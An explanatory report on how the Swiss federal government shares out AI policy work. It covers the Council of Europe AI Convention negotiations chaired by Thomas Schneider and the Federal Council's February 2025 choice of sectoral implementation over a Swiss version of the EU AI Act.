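# Who leads AI policy in the Swiss federal government

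## Which federal bodies make AI policy, and what does each one do?

Switzerland has no ministry for artificial intelligence (AI) and no general AI law. Its government, the Federal Council (German: Bundesrat), sets overall policy, and several departments share the work. In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI Convention, a human-rights treaty, and to adapt Swiss law mostly sector by sector. The Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) is drafting the necessary bill. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM; German: BAKOM) is responsible for non-binding measures such as codes of conduct and industry standards. The Federal Chancellery guides the federal administration's own use of AI.

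### The Federal Council and the making of a law

Parliament elects the seven members of the Federal Council for four years. There is no prime minister. The presidency rotates every year and gives its holder no power to overrule the others. The seven decide jointly, by majority if they cannot agree, and even those who voted against a decision are then supposed to stand behind it. Each member also heads one of seven departments, the Swiss equivalent of ministries. Departments consist of offices, specialised agencies with their own directors and staff, which do most of the drafting. A single minister therefore cannot set Swiss AI policy but can propose it, and the other departments comment on the proposal before the Federal Council decides whether to adopt it.

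Albert Rösti heads the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), which includes OFCOM. Bernard Maissen became OFCOM's director in 2020 and was in the post at the time of the February 2025 decision. Beat Jans heads the Federal Department of Justice and Police (FDJP), which includes the FOJ. Ignazio Cassis took over the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) in 2017. Its Directorate of International Law and its Europe Division have both worked on AI.

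Some of these posts may soon change hands. Guy Parmelin, who heads the Federal Department of Economic Affairs, Education and Research (EAER), will leave the government at the end of 2026 (Erol 2026, *Mit ihr auf dem Ticket könnte es eine ähnliche Dynamik geben*). Parliament will elect his successor on 9 December (Roethlisberger 2026, *Liveticker*). His successor may not take over the EAER, because the seven members of the Federal Council distribute the departments among themselves. In November, *Jans oder Rösti?* (Blunschi 2026) reported rumours that Beat Jans or Albert Rösti might move to economic affairs. If so, either the AI bill or the non-binding measures would get a new minister.

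A federal law usually begins with a mandate from the Federal Council to one department. The responsible office writes a preliminary draft with an explanatory report, and the Federal Council then opens a formal consultation, in which cantons, parties and interest groups comment. The consultation normally lasts at least three months. For example, the Federal Council opened the consultation on a law on large online platforms on 29 October 2025, and it ran until 16 February 2026 (Federal Council, *New law on communication platforms and search engines*, 2025).

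The office then revises the text in response to the replies, and the Federal Council sends a bill to Parliament. The two chambers, the National Council and the Council of States, debate it in turn until they agree on the wording. Opponents then have 100 days from the publication of the final text to collect 50,000 signatures and force a popular vote. Eight cantons acting together can also force one. If nobody demands a vote, or if the voters say yes, the Federal Council decides when the law takes effect. An important treaty also needs Parliament's approval before the government can ratify it, and opponents can demand a popular vote on a treaty that requires new federal laws. The AI bill is still being drafted, and OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the consultation date.

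### How the subject reached OFCOM

Before AI became a matter for the communications office, the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation, part of the EAER, led an interdepartmental working group on it. The Federal Council set up the group in 2018, and it reported in 2019. According to OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), the group found Switzerland well positioned and the general legal framework sufficient in principle, but saw a considerable need for clarification in certain areas of application.

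Instead of an AI law, the Federal Council adopted seven guidelines in 2020 as a frame of reference for the federal administration. Their topics include putting people first, transparency, accountability and safety. They do not bind private companies. OFCOM monitors how the administration applies them. In 2022 the Federal Council set up the Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence (CNAI), through which staff with AI projects in different offices can share experience.

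By 2023 generative AI had drawn public attention to the subject, the EU was working on its AI Act, and members of Parliament were asking the government to clarify the legal position. On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council asked OFCOM, for DETEC, and the Europe Division, for the FDFA, to write an overview report by the end of 2024 on the options for regulating AI. The options had to be compatible with the AI Act and the AI Convention.

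These two bodies were chosen because they already led the coordination group on EU digital policy. They did the work through that group, in which around 25 federal agencies take part. The FOJ and the Directorate of International Law joined them in a smaller core team. The FOJ examined the gaps in Swiss law. OFCOM ran the secretariat and, with help from the FDFA, compared the rules of 20 countries. It also gathered views from business, academia and civil society, largely through the Plateforme Tripartite, a discussion forum open to anyone interested.

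OFCOM's regular work explains much of its role in AI policy. The office regulates telecommunications, manages radio frequencies, licenses broadcasters and prepares media policy. It also represents Switzerland in internet governance, the international discussions about how the internet should be run and regulated. When the Council of Europe and other international organisations took up AI, OFCOM already had staff who knew those forums, including Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations on the AI Convention. This made OFCOM a natural choice to lead while the task was to follow foreign developments and lay out options. The lead changed when the task became writing a statute.

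### The division of labour today

DETEC and the FDFA intended the overview report as a basis for allocating responsibilities and choosing a regulatory approach. The Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence* describes the resulting division of responsibilities, and the Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* adds the data protection commissioner and the intellectual property institute.

| Body | Place in the government | Task in AI policy |
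|---|---|---|
| Federal Office of Justice (FOJ) | FDJP | Drafts the AI bill |
| Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) | DETEC | Coordinates non-binding measures and contributes to the bill |
| Directorate of International Law | FDFA | Handles international AI regulation, including treaty questions |
| Federal Chancellery, digital transformation sector | Staff office of the Federal Council | Sets strategy and requirements for AI use in the administration |
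| Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC) | Independent | Enforces federal data protection law |
| Institute of Intellectual Property | FDJP | Assesses the effects on copyright and patent law |
| Data Science Competence Center | Federal Statistical Office, Department of Home Affairs | Provides data science services |

The FOJ's task has the greatest legal consequences. It must work with OFCOM and the FDFA to turn the AI Convention into Swiss rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The Directorate of International Law works with the FOJ and OFCOM so that the domestic rules fit the treaty.

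The FOJ has no power over AI systems today, but the data protection commissioner does, because the Data Protection Act applies whenever an AI system processes personal data. The commissioner can investigate a company or a federal body and order it to change or stop the processing. Anyone who leaves an important decision about a person entirely to a machine must in principle inform that person. But the commissioner cannot impose fines, and the Act does not cover systems that handle no personal data. Personal data is also getting harder to distinguish from other data because, as OFCOM points out, AI can infer personal information from data that did not look personal at first.

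The table also omits a large part of the government, including the specialist authorities that are in principle responsible for changes to the law in their sectors. For its overview, OFCOM surveyed 66 federal agencies in spring 2024 and received 41 replies. The Federal Office of Police had put clauses on responsible AI use into the contract for a new fingerprint identification system. The Federal Office of Energy was looking for possible measures in its field, and FINMA, the financial market supervisor, already dealt with AI risks in its supervision of financial firms.

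### What OFCOM can and cannot do

OFCOM's current mandate is to work with the FDJP, the FDFA and the EAER on a plan for the measures that will not go into legislation, including sectoral dialogues, guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments. The office can bring an industry together, propose wording for a code of conduct and report on what other federal agencies are doing. It also led on AI as a focus theme of the Digital Switzerland Strategy in 2025, so its coordinating role extends beyond these non-binding measures.

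However, it has no general authority over AI. It does not license AI models, and it cannot order a developer to withdraw a system or fine a company for ignoring a voluntary code. Voluntary codes also could not replace the FOJ's bill. The legal analysis for the overview report concluded that self-regulation by companies would probably not meet the obligations of the AI Convention without government measures.

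The planned platform law would give OFCOM a stronger mandate. Under the draft, it would supervise very large communication platforms and search engines, meaning services that on average 10 per cent of the resident population, or around 900,000 people, use each month. These services would have to let users report certain kinds of unlawful content, give reasons for removing posts and run an internal complaints procedure. They would also have to disclose information about their recommendation systems, keep a public archive of advertisements and give authorities and researchers access to data. Some of these rules would directly affect AI, since recommendation systems often rely on it, but the obligations would depend on a service's size and function. The law would not bring a company that sells AI software to hospitals or employers under OFCOM's supervision.

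### AI inside the administration

The Federal Chancellery (German: Bundeskanzlei) is responsible for how the government uses AI in its own work. It is the staff office of the Federal Council and is not part of any department. The head of its digital transformation sector approved an AI strategy for the administration on 17 March 2025 and informed the Federal Council four days later, according to the Chancellery's *Umsetzungsplan KI-Teilstrategie*. The strategy aims to build skills, earn trust and increase efficiency. The Chancellery's *Use of AI systems within the Federal Administration* allows and encourages employees to use AI, but they must respect data protection and information security, and they remain responsible for whatever the system generates.

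Coordination has been difficult. In September 2024 the Federal Council asked the Chancellery and the Department of Home Affairs to propose improvements by the end of 2025. In its *Internationaler Parallelaudit zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025), the Swiss Federal Audit Office (German: EFK) counted more than 100 AI projects, most of them started by individual offices on their own initiative. It found hardly any link between these projects and the central work on strategy and rules. It also noted a lack of flagship projects that could show the public how the government uses AI responsibly, and warned that poor coordination could leave offices with duplicate or unauthorised IT systems.

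In September 2025 the Federal Council presented its priorities for 2026, which included examining the expansion of a federal AI coordination office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Council announced priorities for 2026*. The Bundesrat's press release of 12 December, *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), announced the more modest step of moving the competence network's contact point from the Federal Statistical Office to the Chancellery on 1 February 2026. The accompanying plan, the Bundeskanzlei's *Konzept zur Weiterentwicklung der Koordination für den Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz*, provided for no additional committees.

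When an office sends in a question, the contact point passes it to whichever part of the network has the expertise, and the answer then becomes available to others. The Federal Chancellery's *Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the contact point also develops guidance and maintains the project database. Departments remain responsible for their own specialist projects, and none of the contact point's listed tasks allows it to stop one.

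The Federal Council had left the funding open in December 2025. Accounts of what happened next conflict, but the evidence fits a reduction from eight measures to six, with only two million francs a year to fund them. The headline of Swiss IT Magazine's *Bundesverwaltung streicht wegen knapper Mittel zwei von sechs KI-Massnahmen* refers to cutting two of six measures, but the article describes a reduction from eight to six. Netzwoche's *Bundesverwaltung kündigt neue Priorisierung ihrer KI-Projekte an* (2026) also reports that six of eight remain, and mentions a cut in funds to two million francs without giving a period. Hediger's *Bundesverwaltung priorisiert KI-Strategiemassnahmen*, the fullest account, specifies that the amount is annual.

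The Chancellery gave up a planned AI handbook for staff and an internal marketplace where offices could find and reuse AI tools. It will expand the existing project database in place of the marketplace. Swiss IT Magazine describes both the handbook and the marketplace as postponed, but Hediger and Netzwoche agree that the handbook is no longer among the planned measures. The six remaining measures are coordination, training, the integration of AI rules into existing governance, a generative AI system for staff, a report on the legal framework and a survey of where AI could improve processes. Some will go ahead more slowly or on a smaller scale than planned, with a review by the end of 2028.

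The cut applies to these supporting measures and does not end the offices' own projects. The database listed 116 of those projects in September 2026, including pollen forecasts, a tool that detects solar panels in aerial photographs and a writing aid for confidential texts. The actual number may be higher, because offices submit projects voluntarily. The government also wants to expand automation. In a report described in Inside IT's *Bund beschleunigt Verwaltungsprozesse mit KI* (2026), the Federal Council said automation could help most with parliamentary business, processing applications, translation, data management and internal support such as procurement checks.

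## What did Thomas Schneider and Switzerland do at the Council of Europe?

Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who heads international relations at OFCOM, chaired the negotiations on the AI Convention from April 2022. They took place at the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. His chairmanship ended in September 2024, and he is now vice-chair of the committee that looks after the convention. Switzerland signed the convention on 27 March 2025 but has not ratified it. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, so it was not yet in force.

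### Schneider's posts

Schneider worked on internet governance before he worked on AI. From 2014 to 2017 he chaired the committee that represents governments in ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Thomas Schneider*, he negotiated a compromise there among governments and other groups on the "IANA stewardship transition", in which the United States gave up oversight of the internet's central registers of names and addresses.

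Schneider also chaired the Council of Europe's committee on media and the information society in 2018 and 2019. From 2019 to 2021 he sat on the bureau, the small group of members who help the chair run a committee, of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). CAHAI studied whether an AI treaty was feasible.

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over from CAHAI and negotiated the treaty. At its first meeting, in Rome on 4–6 April 2022, it elected Schneider chair for one year, renewable once, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022). Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, who had chaired CAHAI, became vice-chair. The CAI re-elected both men for a second year in April 2023, according to the *List of Decisions* (2023).

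That second year would have ended in April 2024, but Schneider was still chair when the CAI met in Strasbourg on 17 September 2024. During that three-day meeting, the members elected Mario Hernández Ramos, a Spanish professor of constitutional law, as chair and Schneider as vice-chair, both until the end of 2025 (Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024)). Some biographies, including the Internet Governance Forum's, still list Schneider as chair.

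The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) began work on 1 January 2026. At its first meeting, in April, it chose the same two men for the same posts, according to the Council of Europe's *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg*.

| Period | Schneider's post |
|---|---|
| April 2022 to September 2024 | Chair of the CAI |
| September 2024 to December 2025 | Vice-chair of the CAI |
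| Since April 2026 | Vice-chair of CDNET |

He has continued to work in Bern while holding these posts. In 2022 he was a vice-director of OFCOM, and the Council of Europe now lists him as the office's head of international relations.

### What a committee chair can and cannot do

The chairmanship did not give Schneider the power to decide what went into the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021) gives a chair no veto and no casting vote. The chair conducts the meetings, sums up the conclusions and can call to order a speaker who strays from the subject. The chair also decides the order of votes on competing proposals when it is unclear, and the Secretary General consults the chair closely on the draft agenda.

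An ad hoc committee such as the CAI, which has a limited task, votes only on procedure. On everything else it tries to agree unanimously, and if it cannot, it makes a majority recommendation and lists the dissenting opinions. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of all 46 member states, then decides whether to adopt the treaty. A chair therefore has to find wording that nearly everyone can accept.

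The CAI gave Schneider one task beyond running meetings. In April 2022 it asked him to prepare a draft text well before its next meeting in September. Whoever prepares a first draft can influence the result, because the delegations then argue over that wording. The delegations could still change the text, and by April 2023 they were working on a revised version of what they called the "Zero Draft".

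Switzerland also had its own representatives. A chair normally keeps the right to speak and vote for their home country, unless that country has sent an additional expert. The Swiss delegation in Rome included Jürg Lindenmann, a legal adviser at the FDFA's Directorate of International Law.

*Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the civil-society project CADE, calls Switzerland instrumental in drafting the treaty. That is a fair description of the chairmanship, but it is harder to say which provisions Switzerland itself wanted, because the meetings were not public and the reports mostly list topics without naming the countries behind each proposal. The report on the April 2023 meeting names only the EU as asking for a change to the text. The EU wanted to restore a clause on settling disputes.

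### How the negotiations ran

At its first meeting, the CAI recommended unanimously that the treaty be legally binding and that states outside the Council of Europe be able to join. The second recommendation explains why so many states took part in the talks. The Council of Europe lists all 46 member states, five observer states (Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States) and six other countries (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay). That makes 57 states, including every member of the G7, though Schneider has spoken of 55. The EU and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry were also involved.

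The United States, Canada and Japan could not formally block anything, because only member states had a vote. But a treaty meant for the whole world would have been worth much less without them, so they probably had more influence than the voting rules gave them.

The work went back and forth between the full committee and a smaller drafting group. In April 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), Schneider and the committee's secretariat presented the drafting group's versions of the preamble and a chapter of the treaty. The full committee asked for changes, and the drafting group rewrote both texts. The committee then commented on three more chapters, which the drafting group revised for the next meeting. Delegations raised questions about definitions, which groups to name as protected from discrimination, and whether the treaty should cover the private sector,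 national defence and national security.

The negotiators were short of time throughout. The Committee of Ministers had set a deadline, and in April 2023 the CAI doubted that it could finish the text by that September. Many delegations also wanted to go through the whole draft a second time. By January 2024 the Council of Europe was aiming to adopt the treaty at its 75th anniversary celebrations in May. Hanne Juncher, the director responsible, told the delegations they had to finish in March (Council of Europe (2024)). Jasper Finke, a German member of the bureau, later recalled significant time pressure, according to Digital Watch's *Pre 2* (2025).

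The CAI finished the text at its tenth meeting, on 11–14 March 2024. The member states' foreign ministers adopted it in Strasbourg on 17 May, as Agence Europe reported. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September, which is why Schneider often calls it the Vilnius Convention.

His public accounts of the bargaining are brief. The day after the talks ended, he told the news agency Keystone-SDA that the will on all sides to make an agreement with global reach had prevailed in the end (The Swiss Times' *Council of Europe committee draws up AI agreement with "global reach"* (2024)). He gave a longer explanation in a speech at an international AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). He said that the principles are simple and clear but that states have enough leeway to fit them into their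 own laws and traditions, so national rules could work together without becoming identical. He did not say in either account which countries had made which concessions.

In the Delhi speech, Schneider also compared AI with engines, which societies have governed for 200 years through thousands of technical, legal and unwritten norms. He argued that nobody should expect one institution or instrument to govern all AI, just as nobody expects one to govern every machine with an engine. Aviation rules are much more uniform across the world than rules for cars, because aviation is global. On this view, the AI Convention is a common base to which countries add rules for particular sectors.

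### What the treaty requires

The AI Convention places obligations on states, which then have to make sure that authorities and companies follow suitable rules. It does not regulate particular technologies. It starts with seven principles for the whole life of an AI system:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- transparency and oversight
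- accountability and responsibility
- reliability
- safe innovation

These principles are broad, but the provisions on remedies are more specific about what they mean for an individual. Suppose a public authority uses an AI system to help decide who receives a benefit, and the authority rejects an application. If the system significantly affects human rights, the state must ensure that relevant information about the system and its use is documented and made available to the people affected. The applicant must get enough information to challenge both the decision and the use of the system, and must be able to complain to a competent authority. People dealing with a chatbot should be told that they are not communicating with a human.

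Risk management is meant to catch problems earlier. States must have AI's actual and possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law assessed repeatedly, and ensure that measures to prevent or reduce harm follow. They must also be able to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but the treaty, unlike the EU AI Act, does not list banned uses.

The CAI developed a method called HUDERIA to help with the assessments. It was still discussing a draft at the September 2024 meeting where Schneider handed over the chair, and CDNET has continued the work.

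Once the treaty is in force, representatives of the states and organisations that have joined will meet as a Conference of the Parties to examine how well they are carrying it out. The Conference can make findings and recommendations and hold public hearings. It has less power than a court or a regulator that can impose fines, so the treaty's effect will depend largely on each country's laws and authorities.

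### The limits and the objections to them

The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take other measures that address the risks and fit the treaty's object and purpose.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists three declarations so far. Norway and the EU will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. Switzerland made no declaration when it signed, so it still has to choose between these two approaches by the time it ratifies.

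Three further limits concern particular activities:

- **National defence** is outside the treaty.
- **National security** is optional. States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, but these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Research and development** is largely outside. The treaty does apply when testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

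Civil-society groups had objected to such exceptions from the beginning. On the day the CAI first met, ECNL's *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* (2022) set out a joint statement's demands that the treaty cover AI used for national security and clearly include civilian uses of systems that could also serve military purposes. The states did not accept the demand on national security. The remedies would have been especially useful in that area, because people often cannot find out that a system has assessed them.

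Official bodies also had doubts. As the last round of talks began in March 2024, the EU's data protection supervisor worried that the draft might not provide a strong and effective legal framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published EDPS Statement regarding Plenary Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. Equinet (2024), a network of 48 equality authorities from 38 European states, sent critical observations the day after the talks ended.

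Schneider's answer to this kind of criticism is essentially the one he gave in Delhi, that leeway allows many more countries to join. The signatures give him some support, since Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have all signed, and a stricter treaty might have kept some of them away. But none of the five has ratified it, so the treaty does not yet bind any state outside Europe.

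The choice on private actors also matters less in the EU, where the AI Act already binds companies. In a country with few AI rules of its own, "other measures" could be quite weak.

### The Swiss signature and the state of the treaty

Switzerland was not among the first to sign the treaty, even though a Swiss official had chaired the talks. Nine states and the EU signed in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, while the Federal Council was still waiting for its overview report. The Federal Council decided in favour of ratification on 12 February 2025. Six weeks later Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for OFCOM, signed in Strasbourg, making Switzerland the fifteenth signatory.

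By signing, Switzerland declared that it intends to join the treaty. Under general treaty law, it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The signature does not oblige Switzerland to ratify or to have its new rules ready by a certain date. Nobody can rely on the treaty in a Swiss court before ratification, which needs Parliament's approval.

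Switzerland's ratification would also help bring the treaty into force. According to eucrim, a journal on European criminal law, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

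On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, the latest being Albania, which signed in June. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs at least four more ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. Even if all four came in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect before April 2027.

Switzerland is one of the 15 member states that have signed, all of which are outside the EU. It is unlikely to be among the first to ratify, because its consultation on the implementing bill will not begin before spring 2027.

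Until the Conference of the Parties exists, CDNET acts as the treaty's custodian, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*. Schneider has continued to promote the treaty abroad, including in bilateral meetings at the Delhi summit. His new committee may also take on new digital technologies other than AI. The delegations discussed this at its first meeting, and the decision is up to the committee, according to the Council of Europe's report on the meeting.

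## Why did the Federal Council decide against a general AI law?

When the Federal Council decided in February 2025 to ratify the AI Convention, it turned down a Swiss version of the EU AI Act. According to the overview report behind the decision, such a law would have placed extensive duties on companies without easing their access to the EU market before 2028. The Federal Council preferred to change sector-specific laws but left room for general rules in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection.

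### How the overview report came about

The 37-page report draws on a survey of federal agencies and an assessment of the economy and relations with the EU, as well as the comparison of 20 countries and the FOJ's legal analysis. In September 2024 Albert Rösti discussed the options with experts from business, academia and civil society, and federal officials met representatives of the cantonal governments. The report covers only federal law, and the cantons would have to implement the AI Convention in their own areas of responsibility.

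Among the 20 foreign countries compared, OFCOM saw no trend towards either horizontal or sectoral AI law. Outside the EU, very few had binding AI rules in autumn 2024. The UK and Israel preferred sectoral rules, which seemed better suited to a fast-changing technology, while Brazil, Canada and South Korea were pursuing horizontal laws. Australia, Japan, Singapore and the United States limited themselves to voluntary guidelines for the private sector. All 20 countries recognised a need to act, and most, unlike Switzerland, had a national AI strategy or action plan.

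The economic evidence was limited. There were no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, and very few companies answered a questionnaire about the effects of the AI Act, probably because the Act was too new for them to have experience of it.

OFCOM assessed the options against the aims of strengthening Switzerland as a place for innovation, protecting fundamental rights (including economic freedom) and increasing public trust in AI. These aims can conflict in practice, although OFCOM calls them complementary. For instance, a duty to document how a system works may increase trust but also costs the company money.

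### Where Swiss law falls short

The FOJ compared the AI Convention with Swiss law as of the end of August 2024. It found that some of the treaty's articles would require no changes to Swiss law, while others had no counterpart in it.

| Swiss law compared with the treaty | Articles of the AI Convention |
|---|---|
| Appears sufficient | 5 (democratic processes and the rule of law), 19 (public consultation) |
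| Does not go far enough | 8 (transparency and oversight), 13 (safe innovation), 14 (remedies), 15 (procedural safeguards) |
| Has no corresponding rules yet | 16 (managing risks and impacts), 26 (bodies that oversee compliance) |

The Data Protection Act already partly fills the gap on risks by requiring an impact assessment in some cases, but it deals with personal data, not AI systems as such.

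Voluntary codes alone would probably not satisfy the treaty, but it is less clear how far government measures must reach into the private sector. The FOJ concluded that the treaty would apply to the private sector only where fundamental rights have an effect between private parties. A person can sometimes invoke such a right directly against another private party, but more often the right takes effect through an ordinary statute, such as an employment law.

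Existing law in other fields was mostly adequate. The general clauses of liability law let courts find fair solutions in individual cases, criminal law applies regardless of the technology an offender uses, and patent law needed no changes. Copyright was more difficult because lawyers disagree about whether it covers training an AI system on protected works. The FOJ saw a need for new rules on some specific points of employment law.

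### The three options and their costs

The cheapest option was to carry on as before. Each specialist authority would amend the laws in its own field when it saw a need, and Switzerland would not ratify the AI Convention. Companies would keep plenty of freedom, and the government would probably need no new institutions. But OFCOM expected the authorities to give different answers to shared questions, such as how to make an automated decision traceable. It thought the resulting contradictions and gaps would serve neither fundamental rights nor public trust.

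The middle option was to ratify the AI Convention while the sectoral work continued. This would bring Swiss protection up to an international standard, and federal agencies would coordinate on problems they share. The treaty leaves a lot of leeway, so OFCOM sketched two versions:

- **Minimal implementation** would put most of the duties on public bodies. Existing supervisors would check compliance, with powers to investigate but perhaps not to issue orders or penalties under the new rules.
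- **Fuller implementation** would put similarly extensive duties on companies. Supervisors could receive stronger powers, and the government might create a new coordination office. Fundamental rights would have better protection, at a higher cost to business.

The most far-reaching option was to ratify the treaty and also pass a product law modelled on the AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans a few uses, sets strict conditions that high-risk systems must meet before they go on sale, requires transparency for limited-risk systems and leaves the rest unregulated. Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU must already comply with it, so a similar Swiss law would probably cost them little extra. Companies that sell only in Switzerland would face these duties for the first time, and OFCOM could not estimate how many products would be affected. Imports from non-EU countries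 that had not adapted their laws to the Act would probably face new trade barriers.

OFCOM did not estimate the cost of any of these options. For a law on the EU model, it cited the EU's estimate, from a 2021 impact assessment, that compliance would cost €100–500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI. Verifying compliance could add another 2–5 per cent. The EU made these estimates three years before it finished the Act, so they are only a rough guide to what Swiss companies would pay.

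### One job application under each option

Suppose a private Swiss employer uses software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. A recruiter looks at the ranking and invites the top ten to an interview.

Because a recruiter makes the final choice, the Data Protection Act's duty to inform people about fully automated decisions would not normally apply, even if the recruiter never opens the applications at the bottom of the list. A rejected candidate may also find it hard to complain of discrimination, because Swiss law covers only some kinds of discrimination by private parties, such as sex discrimination in hiring, which the Gender Equality Act bans.

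If Switzerland had continued sector by sector, employment law would have stayed as it was until the authority responsible for it proposed a change. OFCOM pointed out that the same questions about transparency and discrimination arise outside employment. A bank that uses AI to rank loan applicants raises much the same problem, and a rule in employment law would not help those applicants.

With **minimal implementation** of the treaty, the duty to inform could extend to partly automated decisions, so the employer might have to tell candidates about the ranking. The employer might not have to assess the software's risks, because that duty could apply only to public bodies and a small number of private ones.

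**Fuller implementation** could require such an assessment, perhaps confirmed by an authority. The software might also have to be listed in a public register, and Parliament could strengthen protection against discrimination by private employers.

Under a law **aligned with the AI Act**, the software would count as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. Before selling the product, the developer would have to manage risks, use high-quality data and keep detailed documentation. The employer would also have duties as its user. These rules might prevent some unfair rankings. But the Act gives individuals few rights, so a candidate contesting a rejection would still depend largely on the rules that implement the AI Convention.

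### What the Federal Council decided

The Federal Council settled on the middle option on 12 February 2025. Its press release, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI regulation* (2025), announced that Switzerland would ratify the AI Convention, make the necessary changes to its law and continue work on AI in sectors such as healthcare and transport. OFCOM's page on the decision sets out the terms more precisely:

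- Switzerland will incorporate the AI Convention into its law.
- Where this requires changes to legislation, they should be specific to a sector as far as possible. General rules across sectors are limited to central areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection.
- Non-binding measures, such as voluntary declarations by companies or solutions agreed within an industry, will supplement the legislation.

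The Federal Council wanted both the draft law and the plan for the non-binding measures by the end of 2026. In the plan, DETEC was to pay particular attention to whether the Swiss approach is compatible with the approaches of Switzerland's main trading partners.

The Federal Council rejected a Swiss AI Act, but its decision also includes general rules. People often leave these out when they describe the decision as "sectoral, not horizontal". The law firm Lenz & Staehelin, for example, told clients that Switzerland would maintain its sector-specific framework instead of adopting a general AI law. Homburger, another law firm, mentions the general rules in its summary.

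These general rules are hard to avoid. OFCOM had concluded that even minimal implementation after ratification would require measures across sectors, because transparency, risk assessment and supervision matter in every industry. The Data Protection Act already applies across sectors. OFCOM also left open whether the new provisions should go into existing laws or a new one, so a short AI law could still fit the decision.

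OFCOM's page does not explain why the Federal Council rejected the AI Act's model, or whether it prefers minimal or fuller implementation. The overview report suggests that the amount of regulation and the uncertain benefit for trade were two of the reasons. The preference for sectoral changes suggests a fairly light implementation, but it does not show how much a private employer will have to do.

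### The trade problem

The EU is the main market for Swiss AI products and services, so the best argument for copying the AI Act was that it might make exports easier. That benefit depends on the mutual recognition agreement between Switzerland and the EU. A manufacturer normally has to prove, through a conformity assessment, that a product meets the rules of the country where it will be sold. Under the agreement, one assessment is enough for both markets.

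The agreement covers 20 product sectors, which account for 76 per cent of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Council's factsheet *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The factsheet gives the example of a medium-sized company that makes machine tools for the optical industry and exports most of them, mainly to Italy and Germany. The company needs only one assessment, in Switzerland. Unlike an American competitor, it does not have to appoint an importer or representative in the EU.

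These advantages last only if both sides keep the agreement up to date, and the EU has refused to update it since May 2021 because of unresolved institutional issues. Swiss makers of medical devices have already lost the benefit and now need an assessment by a body in the EU and a representative there, even though Switzerland changed its own law to match the EU's new rules. Copying EU law is therefore not enough to secure access to the EU market.

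The AI Act could cause the same difficulty in 12 of the 20 sectors, including lifts, toys, medical devices and cableways. If a lift had a high-risk AI component, its Swiss manufacturer would need a second assessment in the EU for the AI, as well as a representative there. OFCOM expected these problems to begin in August 2027. It thought the agreement could not cover AI until a wider package of Swiss-EU treaties took effect, in 2028 at the earliest.

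The EU has since changed the timetable. Its amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems:

| Rules of the AI Act | Date of application |
|---|---|
| First bans on certain uses | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most other rules, including transparency for new systems | 2 August 2026 |
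| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that companies lacked technical standards for how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

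The amendments also affect the count of 12 sectors. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery, and the EU will put the relevant safety requirements into its Machinery Regulation. The machine-tool company therefore avoids a second set of AI rules, but it still needs an agreement that is kept up to date with EU machinery law.

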